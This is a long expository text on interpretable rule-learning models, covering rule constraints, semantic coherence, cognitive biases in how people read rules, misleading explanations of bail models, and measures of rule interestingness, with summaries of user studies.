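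If each of five conditions in a rule list could be swapped for one other that fits the data about as well, there could be 2⁵ = 32 lists with about the same accuracy and very different meanings. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and Mahya and Fürnkranz (2025) discuss it in *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models*. Pazzani and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which a search for every decision tree consistent with 20 training examples found more than 25,000. Most people would want a simple tree, but on average 20 of the trees had five or fewer tests.

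CORELS can prove that its list has the best possible score, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a more meaningful list could have an equal or only slightly worse score. The Rashomon effect suggests that choosing meaningful rules may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

Meaningless conditions can also arise by chance. Many algorithms build a rule one condition at a time, and each condition leaves fewer cases for choosing the next. Suppose five patients are left and the algorithm can choose among 20 yes-or-no attributes that are no better than coin tosses. Each attribute has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five diagnoses, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%.

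Pazzani and colleagues blame this effect for many of the wrong-way conditions in their dementia lists. One version of FOCL produced lists with an average of 18.6 conditions, of which 12.1 pointed the wrong way. Another version, which shortened the lists, averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. Shorter lists are easier to check, and these had far fewer wrong-way conditions, but nearly half of their conditions still pointed the wrong way.

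### Making rules point the expected way

One remedy is to tell the algorithm in advance which direction each attribute should take. Pazzani and colleagues specified that dementia becomes more likely with age and with each wrong answer, and less likely with education. When FOCL looked for a condition to add to a rule, it then ignored any that conflicted with these constraints. This is one of the lists it learned:

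| Order | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | more than 5 years of education and fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address | normal |
| Else if | more than 11 years of education and fewer than 2 errors saying the months backwards | normal |
| Else if | more than 17 years of education | normal |
| Else | (default rule) | impaired |

They compared the two methods on 50 splits of the data, each with 210 patients for learning and 105 for testing. The lists were 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% without them, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy. The constraints may even help when data are scarce. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2012) recommends this kind of domain knowledge for sparse data because it reduces the range of models the algorithm has to choose from.

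Pazzani and colleagues then asked two neurologists to rate, from 0 to 10, their willingness to use 32 of these lists, half of them learned with the constraints. The constraints raised the average rating from 3.25 to 5.56 for one neurologist and from 0.25 to a still low 2.38 for the other. Both neurologists' ratings were more strongly related to the number of wrong-way conditions than to the length of the list. This is useful evidence that length is not all that matters, but the sample is very small, and the neurologist who gave the higher ratings had worked on the project for a year and knew its aim.

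The constrained list helps explain that reluctance, because direction constraints address only one reason a rule can carry little meaning. Every condition points in the expected direction, but the third rule classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even if they fail both of the list's tasks. The list's cut-offs of 5, 11 and 17 years are also no easier to justify than those in the original list.

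A later paper by the same three researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), extended the comparison to a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Rules learned with the constraints were again at least as accurate as those learned without them, and on average the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules. Both studies used expert raters, so they do not show whether lay readers would notice a wrong-way condition. Lay readers might notice one that involves knowing the date, but few would know the right direction for one that involves blood urea.

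Doctors sometimes have detailed knowledge to compare a model with. Clinical decisions rely heavily on established protocols, often written as rules, and Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) evaluate learned models against them in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*.

### Choosing conditions that belong together

Another remedy is to favour rules whose conditions have related meanings, a property called semantic coherence. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) changed a standard rule-learning algorithm to take this into account. Fürnkranz and colleagues report an earlier study in which people rated rules about cities and about corruption in different countries, and many trusted a rule more if its conditions were closely related.

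Mahya and Fürnkranz start with several sets of rules and recombine their conditions into a more coherent one. To measure how closely two attributes are related, they place both in a hierarchy of concepts and calculate

similarity = 2 × depth of the closest shared concept / (depth of one attribute + depth of the other).

Suppose "marital status" and "relationship" are both three steps below the top of the hierarchy, under "family", which is two steps down. Their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If "marital status" and "education" share only a concept one step down, "personal attribute", their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. A rule's coherence is the average similarity of all its pairs of attributes, and the algorithm looks for rules with a high value of

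(1 − α) × fit to the data + α × coherence.

With α at 0, the algorithm ignores coherence. Mahya and Fürnkranz recommend 0.8. The table compares the two settings on four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 0.8 | Similarity, α = 0 | Similarity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis survival | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| High income | 81.5% | 80.3% | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Heart disease | 79.6% | 80.0% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
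| Titanic survival | 69.7% | 71.9% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Coherence rose on all four datasets, the number of rules fell, and accuracy barely fell. The random forests that supplied the original rules were more accurate, by 4 points on the Titanic data, but most of that gap existed even when the algorithm ignored coherence. Choosing an α of 0.8 makes the method look better, because the researchers picked it after seeing these results and accuracy rose and fell between settings. Accuracy was lower with α at 1 than at 0.8 on every dataset.

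Mahya and Fürnkranz did not test the coherent rules on people, so it is less clear that these rules mean more to a reader. Their example of a highly coherent rule predicts a high salary for someone who is married and is a wife. Being a wife implies being married, so the rule scores highly because its conditions are redundant. Their example of low coherence includes a rule that predicts a high salary for someone who is married, is at least 44 and has a master's degree. These conditions come from different areas of life, but most readers could explain why experience and education might increase pay. Coherence is therefore at best a rough guide to meaning, because it doesn't measure whether the conditions have any connection with the prediction.

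### Looking for causes

Causal rule learning looks for conditions that would affect the outcome if someone could change them, usually by comparing cases that are alike in other respects. In the invented pneumonia figures, this means comparing patients who received the same care. Among those in ordinary care, 30% of patients with asthma died, compared with 12% of the others, so the rule would become "asthma raises the risk". A hospital needs to know this when it decides whom to admit.

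Causal methods are in principle the best answer to the problem of stand-ins, but they work only if the data record the relevant causes. The real pneumonia data had 46 attributes, covering medical history, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but none recorded who had received intensive care. Even with that attribute, the data would have included few patients with asthma who received ordinary care. Some patients with asthma may also have survived because they sought help early, and comparing patients who received the same care would miss this unless the data recorded it too. Randomly assigning patients to different kinds of care would avoid these problems, but Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical.

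Language models are a cheaper source of background knowledge than a panel of neurologists. Before learning starts, a researcher can use one to suggest relevant attributes and whether each should make the outcome more or less likely. The researcher can also use it to check the finished rules for conditions that look odd. This is most promising for well-documented relationships, such as the one between age and dementia.

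The weakness of this approach is that a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any rule, true or false. Researchers can test for this by asking separately about a learned rule and its opposite, and counting how often the model justifies both. Even a model that passed would mainly be checking whether a rule agrees with what people have already written. It could help remove conditions that point the wrong way from a rule list for dementia, but it would have difficulty telling a true rule that is not yet known from a mistaken one.

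### When prior knowledge hides a real surprise

Direction constraints have the same difficulty. Pazzani and colleagues acknowledge that their version of FOCL cannot include a condition that violates a constraint, however strongly the data support it. They planned to soften the constraints so that a rule could include such a condition if no other was informative enough. They also accept that violations, if needed for accuracy, could lead researchers to new insights.

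A strict constraint could have hidden the clearest sign of a problem in the data. If the researchers had specified that asthma can never lower the risk, the strange asthma rule would not have appeared and nobody would have asked the doctors about it. The data would still have understated the danger for any other group that received unusually good care, such as the patients with chest pain.

A safer approach is to learn the rules both with and without the constraints and ask an expert about the differences. If the constrained version is much less accurate, it may have excluded a real pattern, which could be a discovery or a flaw in the data. But accuracy may drop only slightly even when the constraints are wrong. When Pazzani and colleagues deliberately reversed all their constraints, so that greater age counted as evidence against dementia, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%.

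## What makes a rule convincing, and how rules are misread

The two neurologists who rated the dementia lists did not have to diagnose anyone with them. They had to say how willing they would be to use each list, which depends on whether its rules seem right as well as on whether they are easy to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two rules for recognizing poisonous mushrooms that show how far these can come apart:

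- If it smells foul, it is poisonous.
- If it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, it is poisonous.

The same learning algorithm, run with different settings, produced both rules from a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. The short rule covers 2,160 of them and the long one 2,192, both without error. Applying the short rule only requires smelling the mushroom, while the long one requires five checks and some knowledge of fungi. The short rule is therefore more comprehensible, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think the long one looks more plausible because it doesn't rest on a single feature.

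A reader who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, acknowledge that in many cases the opposite may be true. They argue that a rule should seem plausible to the extent that the data support it.

### Which rules people prefer

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five crowdsourced experiments on plausibility, collecting 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants saw two learned rules, usually one short and one long, and said which was more plausible on a five-step scale. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without being able to tell which rules were correct, and paired rules that covered similar numbers of cases. They used a quiz to screen out careless participants. Some questions showed the same rule twice with the conditions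 reordered, so the right answer was no preference.

The first experiment tested whether people prefer shorter rules. In the table, a correlation of 0 means length made no difference, and a positive correlation means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in countries | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
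| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length had no clear effect for the other two topics. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. The researchers treated every judgment as a separate data point, although many were about the same pair, so the result is less certain than it would be with 250 independent judgments.

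The content of a rule may matter more than its length. For the fourth experiment, other crowdworkers rated how relevant individual attributes or conditions were to the prediction, and the researchers compared these ratings with the preferences from the first experiment. For cities, people preferred rules with more relevant conditions. For mushrooms, they tended to prefer the rule that contained the most relevant single attribute (a correlation of 0.27), even though the average relevance of a rule's attributes had a slightly negative effect (−0.11). Apparently one convincing condition can make up for several weak ones, which would help explain the preference for longer rules, since each extra condition is another chance to include something the reader finds convincing. However, the ratings are weak evidence, and they had no clear effect for traffic accidents, where only six people rated the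 attributes.

The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules that mention familiar things. People asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger tend to choose Hong Kong because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. The researchers estimated the familiarity of each condition from how central its Wikipedia article is in the network of links between articles. They found no statistically significant effect, but a well-connected article is only a rough sign that a crowdworker has heard of its subject.

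### Why this doesn't contradict the timing experiments

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that people sometimes rate larger models as easier to understand. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, 100 students compared pairs of decision trees and rule models on two subjects, labour and contact lenses. The students rated the larger models as more comprehensible for labour, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred the smaller ones for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that complex models are harder to understand without prior knowledge, while people who know the subject may benefit from the extra steps and attributes. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute, sorted into those for and against the diagnosis.

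These results are compatible with the alien experiments, in which longer rule sets slowed readers down. Those readers had to apply the rules, and they could not have known anything about an alien's diet. The crowdworkers and students could give their opinions without applying the rules, and they often knew something about the subject. A long rule can take more time to check and also seem better supported, because it mentions more things. The amount of added length also matters, since someone may welcome three extra conditions in one rule without wanting 30 extra rules in a list.

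A short rule is often better for recognizing something and a long one for describing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues take this distinction from Michalski, a pioneer of rule learning. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants from other animals, but someone who had never seen one would learn more from "if it is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk". This second rule starts from the predicted class and lists its typical features. A rule list makes predictions with the first kind of rule, so readers who treat it as a description may be disappointed or draw the wrong conclusions.

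### "If", "only if" and "and"

Kliegr and colleagues review 20 cognitive biases that could distort how people interpret rules. They apply findings from general psychology to machine learning and call for experiments to test whether those findings hold there, so their review is more useful as a list of possible biases than as evidence about readers of rule lists. They also mention the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many biases come from mental shortcuts that usually work well and fail only in unsuitable settings. For example, a person who gives more detail often does know more, so it is not foolish to find a detailed rule convincing.

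One of the simplest ways to misread a rule is to take "if" as "only if", which everyday speech encourages. A child who hears "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" will usually conclude that there is no television without homework. Someone who makes the same inference from "if it smells foul, it is poisonous" will conclude that a mushroom without a foul smell is safe, which could be fatal. This rule comes from a list whose next rule identifies another 1,152 poisonous mushrooms by their buff-coloured gills.

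Reading "if" as "only if" is sometimes correct in a rule list. The list "if missed a payment, default; else repay" predicts default only for borrowers who have missed a payment. That is no longer true if another rule also predicts default, so a reader has to check the whole list before making the inference. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test this misreading, and how natural it is in conversation does not show how often it happens with learned rules.

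Researchers have tested whether people misunderstand "and". In ordinary English, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. Suppose a rule predicts a high quality of life for "capital cities and ports", and a dataset has 40 capitals and 200 ports, including 15 cities that are both. The rule covers only those 15 cities, but a reader who takes "and" as "or" will think it covers 225. To this reader, each extra condition seems to make the rule cover more cases, when it can only reduce the number or leave it the same.

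In the second experiment, new participants compared the same pairs of rules after a harder quiz. Some quiz questions included a rule whose conditions could not all be true at once, and the right answer was to prefer the other rule. For cities, the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.20 to −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. For mushrooms, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. So misunderstanding "and" may explain the preference for longer rules about cities, but it probably doesn't fully explain that preference for mushrooms.

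With the harder quiz, the share of people who failed rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. This suggests that many did not notice when a rule could never apply, even though the printed rules said that all the conditions had to hold "simultaneously". However, the harder quiz both taught participants about "and" and removed those who got too many questions wrong, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better understanding from the effect of more careful participants.

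Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest using "and" to connect whole statements instead of categories, because psychologists have found it less ambiguous that way. "If the city is a capital and the city has a port" is longer than "capital cities and ports", but its "and" is harder to misread as "or". They did not test this wording on learned rules.

### When an extra condition makes a rule seem more likely

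The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. As Fürnkranz and colleagues report, 85% of people chose the feminist bank teller. But if five out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. For any A and B,

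Pr(A and B) ≤ Pr(A).

People seem to choose the more detailed answer because it sounds more like Linda. Some psychologists think part of the effect occurs because participants understand "and" or "probable" differently from the experimenters.

It is tempting to explain the preference for longer rules in the same way, but an extra condition in a rule is not quite the same as an extra fact about Linda. It cannot increase the number of cases a rule covers, but it can make the rule's prediction more accurate. In other words, Pr(C given A and B) can be higher or lower than Pr(C given A). The invented bank data from the discussion of correlated attributes show both:

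| Rule's conditions | Borrowers covered | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| missed a payment | 200 | 77% |
| missed a payment and prepaid phone | 180 | 80% |
| missed a payment and no prepaid phone | 20 | 50% |

A reader who trusts the prepaid phone rule more than the rule with one condition is right that it is more often correct. She would be wrong to think that it catches more defaulters, or that any extra condition must improve a rule. In the first experiment, the researchers matched the rules for the number of cases they covered, and most were about equally accurate, so the data gave little reason to prefer either length. The results show that some people prefer longer rules, but this doesn't mean that they commit the conjunction fallacy. They may have found one of the extra conditions persuasive.

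### Nine out of ten or 80 out of 100

Kliegr and colleagues compare two rules that predict a good rating for films released in 2006. One applies to films in English and is right 80% of the time. The other applies to films by a particular director and is right 90% of the time, but is based on only a tenth as much data. If the English rule is right for 80 of 100 films and the director rule for 9 of 10, their 95% intervals, calculated as for the stroke list, are about 71% to 87% and 59% to 98%, so the director rule may well be the worse of the two.

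People tend to pay too much attention to a percentage and too little to the number of cases behind it. Psychologists have found this even among colleagues who knew statistics. The third experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues tested for this tendency using learned rules about films. One group saw only the rules, while another also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. For example, one rule covered 995 films and was right for about 52% of them, while a longer rule covered 55 films and was right for about 53%.

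| | Correlation with plausibility, numbers hidden | Correlation with plausibility, numbers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rule | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Number of cases behind it | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Participants who saw the statistics preferred more accurate rules, but the number of films behind a rule had no clear effect on their preference. This is the most direct evidence that people misread the statistics attached to rules, though it comes from only 160 judgments per group on a single topic. The text may also have steered participants toward accuracy, since it repeated and explained each percentage without saying why a percentage based on many films is more reliable.

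To reduce such errors, Kliegr and colleagues recommend writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%". They base this advice on extensive psychological research, but participants in the film experiment saw counts next to the percentages and still neglected the number of cases. Showing counts alone might work better. A rule list could also print an interval beside each prediction, as the stroke list does, though readers would then have to understand intervals.

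### Reading a rule as a cause

In an earlier study of rules about cities, people gave a high rating to the rule "if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics, quality of life is high". A mayor might conclude that hosting the Olympics would improve life in her city. But rich cities with good transport may be more likely to be hosts, in which case hosting the Games would not necessarily help. The rule describes only a correlation, as does the asthma rule for pneumonia patients.

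The way people check their ideas could make this mistake harder to notice. Kliegr and colleagues describe a task by the psychologist Peter Wason in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule is only that the numbers increase, but people find it hard to discover, probably because they mostly propose sequences that fit their current guess, such as 3, 5, 7. Likewise, a reader who thinks the Olympics improve cities may think of pleasant host cities but not of equally rich cities that have never hosted the Games. This is an inference from general psychology, since neither Wason's task nor the five experiments tested whether people read learned rules as causes.

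Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that relevance ratings failed to predict which rules about traffic accidents people preferred because the conditions were mostly geographic regions, which correlate with accidents without causing them. If so, readers may find a rule more convincing when they can imagine how its conditions would produce the outcome, whether or not the conditions actually produce it. The experiments on relevance are only weak evidence for this.

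### What readers add to a clear explanation

These misreadings all involve information that the rule doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this problem more generally with 200 participants, using accurate explanations of two simple models, a decision tree and a logistic regression. Participants judged statements about what an explanation communicated and statements about what it left unspecified.

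An applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her loan if she had earned £2,000 more. She could wrongly infer that income is the most important attribute in the model, although the explanation covers only one way to change the decision. Participants were better at recognizing the information an explanation contained than the information it omitted. They best understood lists of how important each attribute is and pictures of where the model's prediction changes, but they also over-interpreted these most often. Participants who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits.

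This is a serious problem for the claim that anyone can understand a rule because anyone can read it. It is less clear whether the problem applies to rule lists, because Xuan and colleagues did not test them. The closest thing they tested was probably the structure of the decision tree. Participants found a model's structure harder to understand, but it was also less misleading. The same might be true of rule lists, especially long ones.

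Even a short list leaves a lot unspecified. Someone who reads the three-rule CORELS list for re-arrest may assume that the top rule is the most important, but the order of the rules has no effect on the predictions. They may also assume that a man of 19 with no prior offences is as likely to be re-arrested as someone with ten. The list predicts re-arrest for both, but it gives no probabilities.

### Acceptable rules for an unacceptable model

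In the most worrying experiment, readers understood the rules well enough but got a false idea of another model from them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. Their 47 participants, whom they call domain experts, were all law students who knew at least something about bail decisions, and 16 claimed in-depth knowledge.

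The researchers first asked the students which of 37 attributes a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected mainly to race and gender. The attributes they most wanted were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the attributes the students most wanted. The model consisted of readable rules, but most participants saw only an explanation of it, also written as rules. Each of 41 students saw one version and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

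| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four attributes | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted ones | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

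Students who saw an explanation with the wanted attributes but without race or gender were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its real rules. The explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity is unlikely to account for the difference. The reasons students wrote down were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning was evidently not enough.

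As Rudin's objection to relying on fidelity implies, even perfect fidelity would not prevent this. If two attributes always have the same value, an explanation can use the one readers approve of in place of the one the model uses. In practice, the match only has to be close. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an acceptable-looking explanation of an unacceptable model exists if

a + 2b + c ≤ t.

Here a is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the original model, and b is how often the best model built without the objectionable attributes disagrees with the original. The fidelity lost when an explanation of this second model must also leave out those attributes is c, and t is the share of cases in which the reader tolerates disagreement. If a and b are each 1% and c is 0.5%, a reader who tolerates 3.5% disagreement can be misled. The value of b is small when other attributes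 reveal the missing ones, as a postcode may reveal race.

The experiment had only about ten participants for each version, and they were law students rather than judges. But the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The same problem could also arise unintentionally, because an algorithm that looks only for short rules with high fidelity may happen to replace race with postcode.

The results also give one reason to favour readable models. Nearly all the students who saw the model's own rules rejected it, so the rules helped them notice what they considered a serious fault. In a further test, six students could ask for different explanations, including one that showed how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model. This suggests that letting readers question an explanation may help, though they have to know what to ask.

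### Putting rules into plain language

Printing rules as ordinary sentences can make them easier to read, but it doesn't prevent misreadings. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a template that began "if the mushroom has the following properties (simultaneously)". A template like this can preserve every condition and add nothing. Their participants still had trouble with "and" and with small samples, even though those in the film experiment also got a plain-language explanation of the numbers.

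A language model can write a more natural explanation. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied such explanations for a system that detects fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people, who said they judge reviews by cues such as personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotions. The researchers included these cues in instructions for a language model, which then explained the system's decisions. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions.

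Participants gave these ratings themselves, so the ratings reflect what people liked, not whether they understood the system correctly. Persuasiveness is also a doubtful merit, since a convincing text can make people accept wrong advice. Naveed and colleagues recognize that free-form explanations can persuade too much, and they don't claim their method is better in general. A larger problem is that they wanted the explanations to match how people reason about reviews. If the detector relied on a statistical pattern in the wording, an explanation about believable emotions could satisfy the reader and still give the wrong reason for the detector's decision.

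Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they used them. They trained programs to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with one of four goals, such as surviving or eating dots, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from different explanations. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the program in a similar situation, 34.9% with a description and chart of expected rewards, and 28.7% with a plain-language description of the next move, compared with 25% for guessing. How easy people found an explanation, and how well they thought they understood it, did not correlate with their accuracy. With the description of the next move, people who felt more confident were right less often.

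This is a good reason not to accept ratings of clarity as proof of understanding. It doesn't show that plain language is a bad way to explain rules, because a sentence about one move contains little information about a program's goal, however well written. Neither study used rule lists, so their results can only suggest what to look for in a rewritten rule.

Suppose someone rewrote the diabetes rule from the disease list as "Older people who are overweight often develop diabetes, because excess weight makes the body respond less well to insulin." This is easy to read and medically reasonable, but it replaces the exact limits with "older" and "overweight", leaves out the earlier rules, and adds a cause that the list doesn't contain. It also turns a prediction about a patient into a claim about people in general. A more faithful version would be "The list predicts diabetes for patients aged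 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2, unless the lung cancer rule or the first depression rule applies."

The faithful version is duller, and readers might well rate it lower. A hospital could still add the sentence about insulin if it labelled the sentence as medical background and had a doctor check it. To test the rewritten rule, the hospital could show it to someone who has not seen the list and ask which of several patients the rule covers. If the answers differ from the list's predictions, the rewriting has changed the rule.

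## The difference between a true rule and a useful one

A reader can interpret a rule correctly and still gain nothing from it. *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken, 2005) gives a classic example: "If the patient is pregnant, then the patient is female." The rule is accurate, easy to follow and consistent with everything doctors know, but no doctor would learn anything from it. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps its reader do a task, so usefulness depends on the task as well as the rule.

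### Support, confidence and lift

Algorithms that search data for rules often find thousands of them, so researchers use scores to pick out the best. Three common scores compare how often a rule's conditions (A) and its prediction (C) hold, separately and together:

support = Pr(A and C)

confidence = Pr(A and C) / Pr(A)

lift = Pr(A and C) / (Pr(A) × Pr(C))

Support is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions and have the predicted outcome. Confidence is how often the prediction is right when the conditions hold. Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all cases that have the predicted outcome. A lift of 1 means the outcome is as common among the cases the rule covers as it is overall, and a lift of 3 means it is three times as common.

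Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients. Of these, 5,200 are female, 250 stayed in the maternity ward, and 1,000 returned within a month of going home.

| Rule | Conditions hold | Prediction also holds | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If pregnant, female | 300 | 300 | 3.0% | 100% | 1.9 |
| If in labour, maternity ward | 200 | 198 | 2.0% | 99% | 39.6 |
| If taking paracetamol, no return | 2,000 | 1,800 | 18.0% | 90% | 1.0 |
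| If taking two particular medicines together, return | 400 | 120 | 1.2% | 30% | 3.0 |

The paracetamol rule is right 90% of the time only because 90% of all patients don't return, as its lift of 1 shows. But lift doesn't identify obvious rules. The pregnancy rule's lift of 1.9 is the highest possible in these data for a rule predicting "female", and the labour rule has higher values than the medicine rule on all three scores. Yet the medicine rule is the only one of the four that would give a doctor something to investigate. Sicker patients may be the ones who take both medicines, and the combination may be harmless, but the hospital would have good reason to check.

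Each risk in the stroke list is close to a confidence score, calculated from the patients who reach that rule. The top rule's risk of 58.9% is about four times the overall rate of 14%, so the rule has the highest lift in the list. The rule is also one of the least surprising to a cardiologist, because hemiplegia often results from an earlier stroke.

### Unexpected rules and actionable rules

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientists Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proposed two reasons why a true pattern might interest someone. It may be unexpected, meaning that it conflicts with or changes what the person believes, or actionable, meaning that the person can act on it to her advantage. They considered actionability more important but hard to calculate, so they proposed using unexpectedness as a stand-in, arguing that the two usually go together.

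One way to measure unexpectedness is to calculate how far a rule should shift a reader's beliefs. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that the two medicines interact badly. She would expect to see a pattern like the one in the table 80% of the time if they do, and 10% of the time if they don't. By Bayes' rule, her belief should rise to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

The pregnancy rule would not change her beliefs. But somebody has to write down what the reader believes before software can calculate this. Carvalho and colleagues note that writing these beliefs down takes users a lot of time, and that the result applies only to one user and one subject.

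Unexpectedness is also a better guide for someone exploring data than for someone using a finished list. If a hospital finds that patients born in March stay slightly longer, the finding is unexpected, but the hospital probably can't use it. The rule "if the patient missed the last two appointments, she will miss the next one" surprises nobody, but a receptionist can act on it by phoning the patient. Much of the stroke list is also unsurprising. A cardiologist already knows that a previous stroke is a bad sign, but she may not know whether the risk is 20% or 50%, and that could affect the treatment.

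### How well the scores match experts' interest

Researchers have invented many scores that can be calculated from the data alone. *Ranking association rules by clustering through interestingness* (de Carvalho, de Paula and colleagues, 2018) counts more than 50, so a user who wants to rank rules must first choose a score. The obvious test is to show the rules to experts and compare their opinions with the scores.

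In *Comparison between Objective Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (2004), a medical expert judged rules learned from hepatitis data. Of the scores compared, recall and a version of the chi-squared statistic came closest to the expert's opinion. Recall is the share of cases with a given outcome that a rule covers, and the chi-squared statistic measures how far two things are from being unrelated. The study concluded that some scores can identify interesting rules to some extent. *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures* (2004) made a similar comparison. According to Carvalho and colleagues, it covered about 40 scores but used only one medical dataset.

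Carvalho and colleagues tested 11 scores, including lift, on eight Brazilian datasets about students, researchers, intensive care patients and census households. Five algorithms produced between 232 and 20,253 rules per dataset. For each dataset, the team averaged the rankings from all 11 scores and selected three rules from the top, three from the middle and three from the bottom. An expert who knew the data then rated the nine rules from 1 (already known) to 3 (new knowledge). The team counted a score as effective if its ranking correlated with the expert's ratings at 0.6 or more in the right direction.

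Only 31 of the 88 correlations (35%) were that strong. Lift's correlation was strong enough on four of the eight datasets, but it was slightly in the wrong direction on the data about researchers' productivity. No score was clearly the best. The worst was designed to detect surprising rules, and it favours attributes that reveal little about the outcome on their own. Evidently, experts don't always find such attributes interesting.

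The 35% average combines very different results for different subjects. In the three datasets about students, 26 of 33 correlations were strong, compared with only five of 55 in the other five datasets. Each dataset had only one expert, so this difference may reflect the experts as much as the subjects. With only nine ratings, a correlation also has to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so some of the 31 strong correlations may be due to chance.

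The ratings measured novelty, so they don't show which rules the experts could have acted on. The study is still useful evidence against treating a high score as a sign that a rule is worth reading. Carvalho and colleagues also cite research in which medical experts found fewer than 1% of the discovered rules interesting, and other research in which rules that were only about 40% to 60% accurate gave doctors new insights.

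### What people can do with a rule

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to give people a task and see whether rules help them do it. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which people without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. An invented computer system advised either a higher or a lower dose than usual. Each experiment had three groups of 15 people. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. Another saw similar past situations, and the third saw no explanation.

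The first experiment tested whether people came to understand the system. Its advice followed six simple rules. For example, it advised a lower dose for more than 17 minutes of planned exercise and a higher dose for less than six hours of sleep. Participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice. They then predicted its advice in 30 new situations, without explanations, and picked the factor that decided it. In the second experiment, which had different participants, the system's advice was right only two-thirds of the time. Participants learned this from feedback and then made 30 decisions while seeing the advice and explanations.

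| Measure | People who saw rules, compared with those who saw no explanation |
|---|---|
| Picking the decisive factor | better |
| Predicting the advice in a new situation | no significant difference |
| Feeling that they understood the system | stronger |
| Following the system's advice | more often |
| Making correct decisions | no significant difference |

Rules therefore helped people name the factor behind a piece of advice, but did not clearly help them predict what the system would do next. Someone might learn that temperature mattered but not remember the threshold or know what would happen in a different situation. People's confidence in their understanding was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted the advice.

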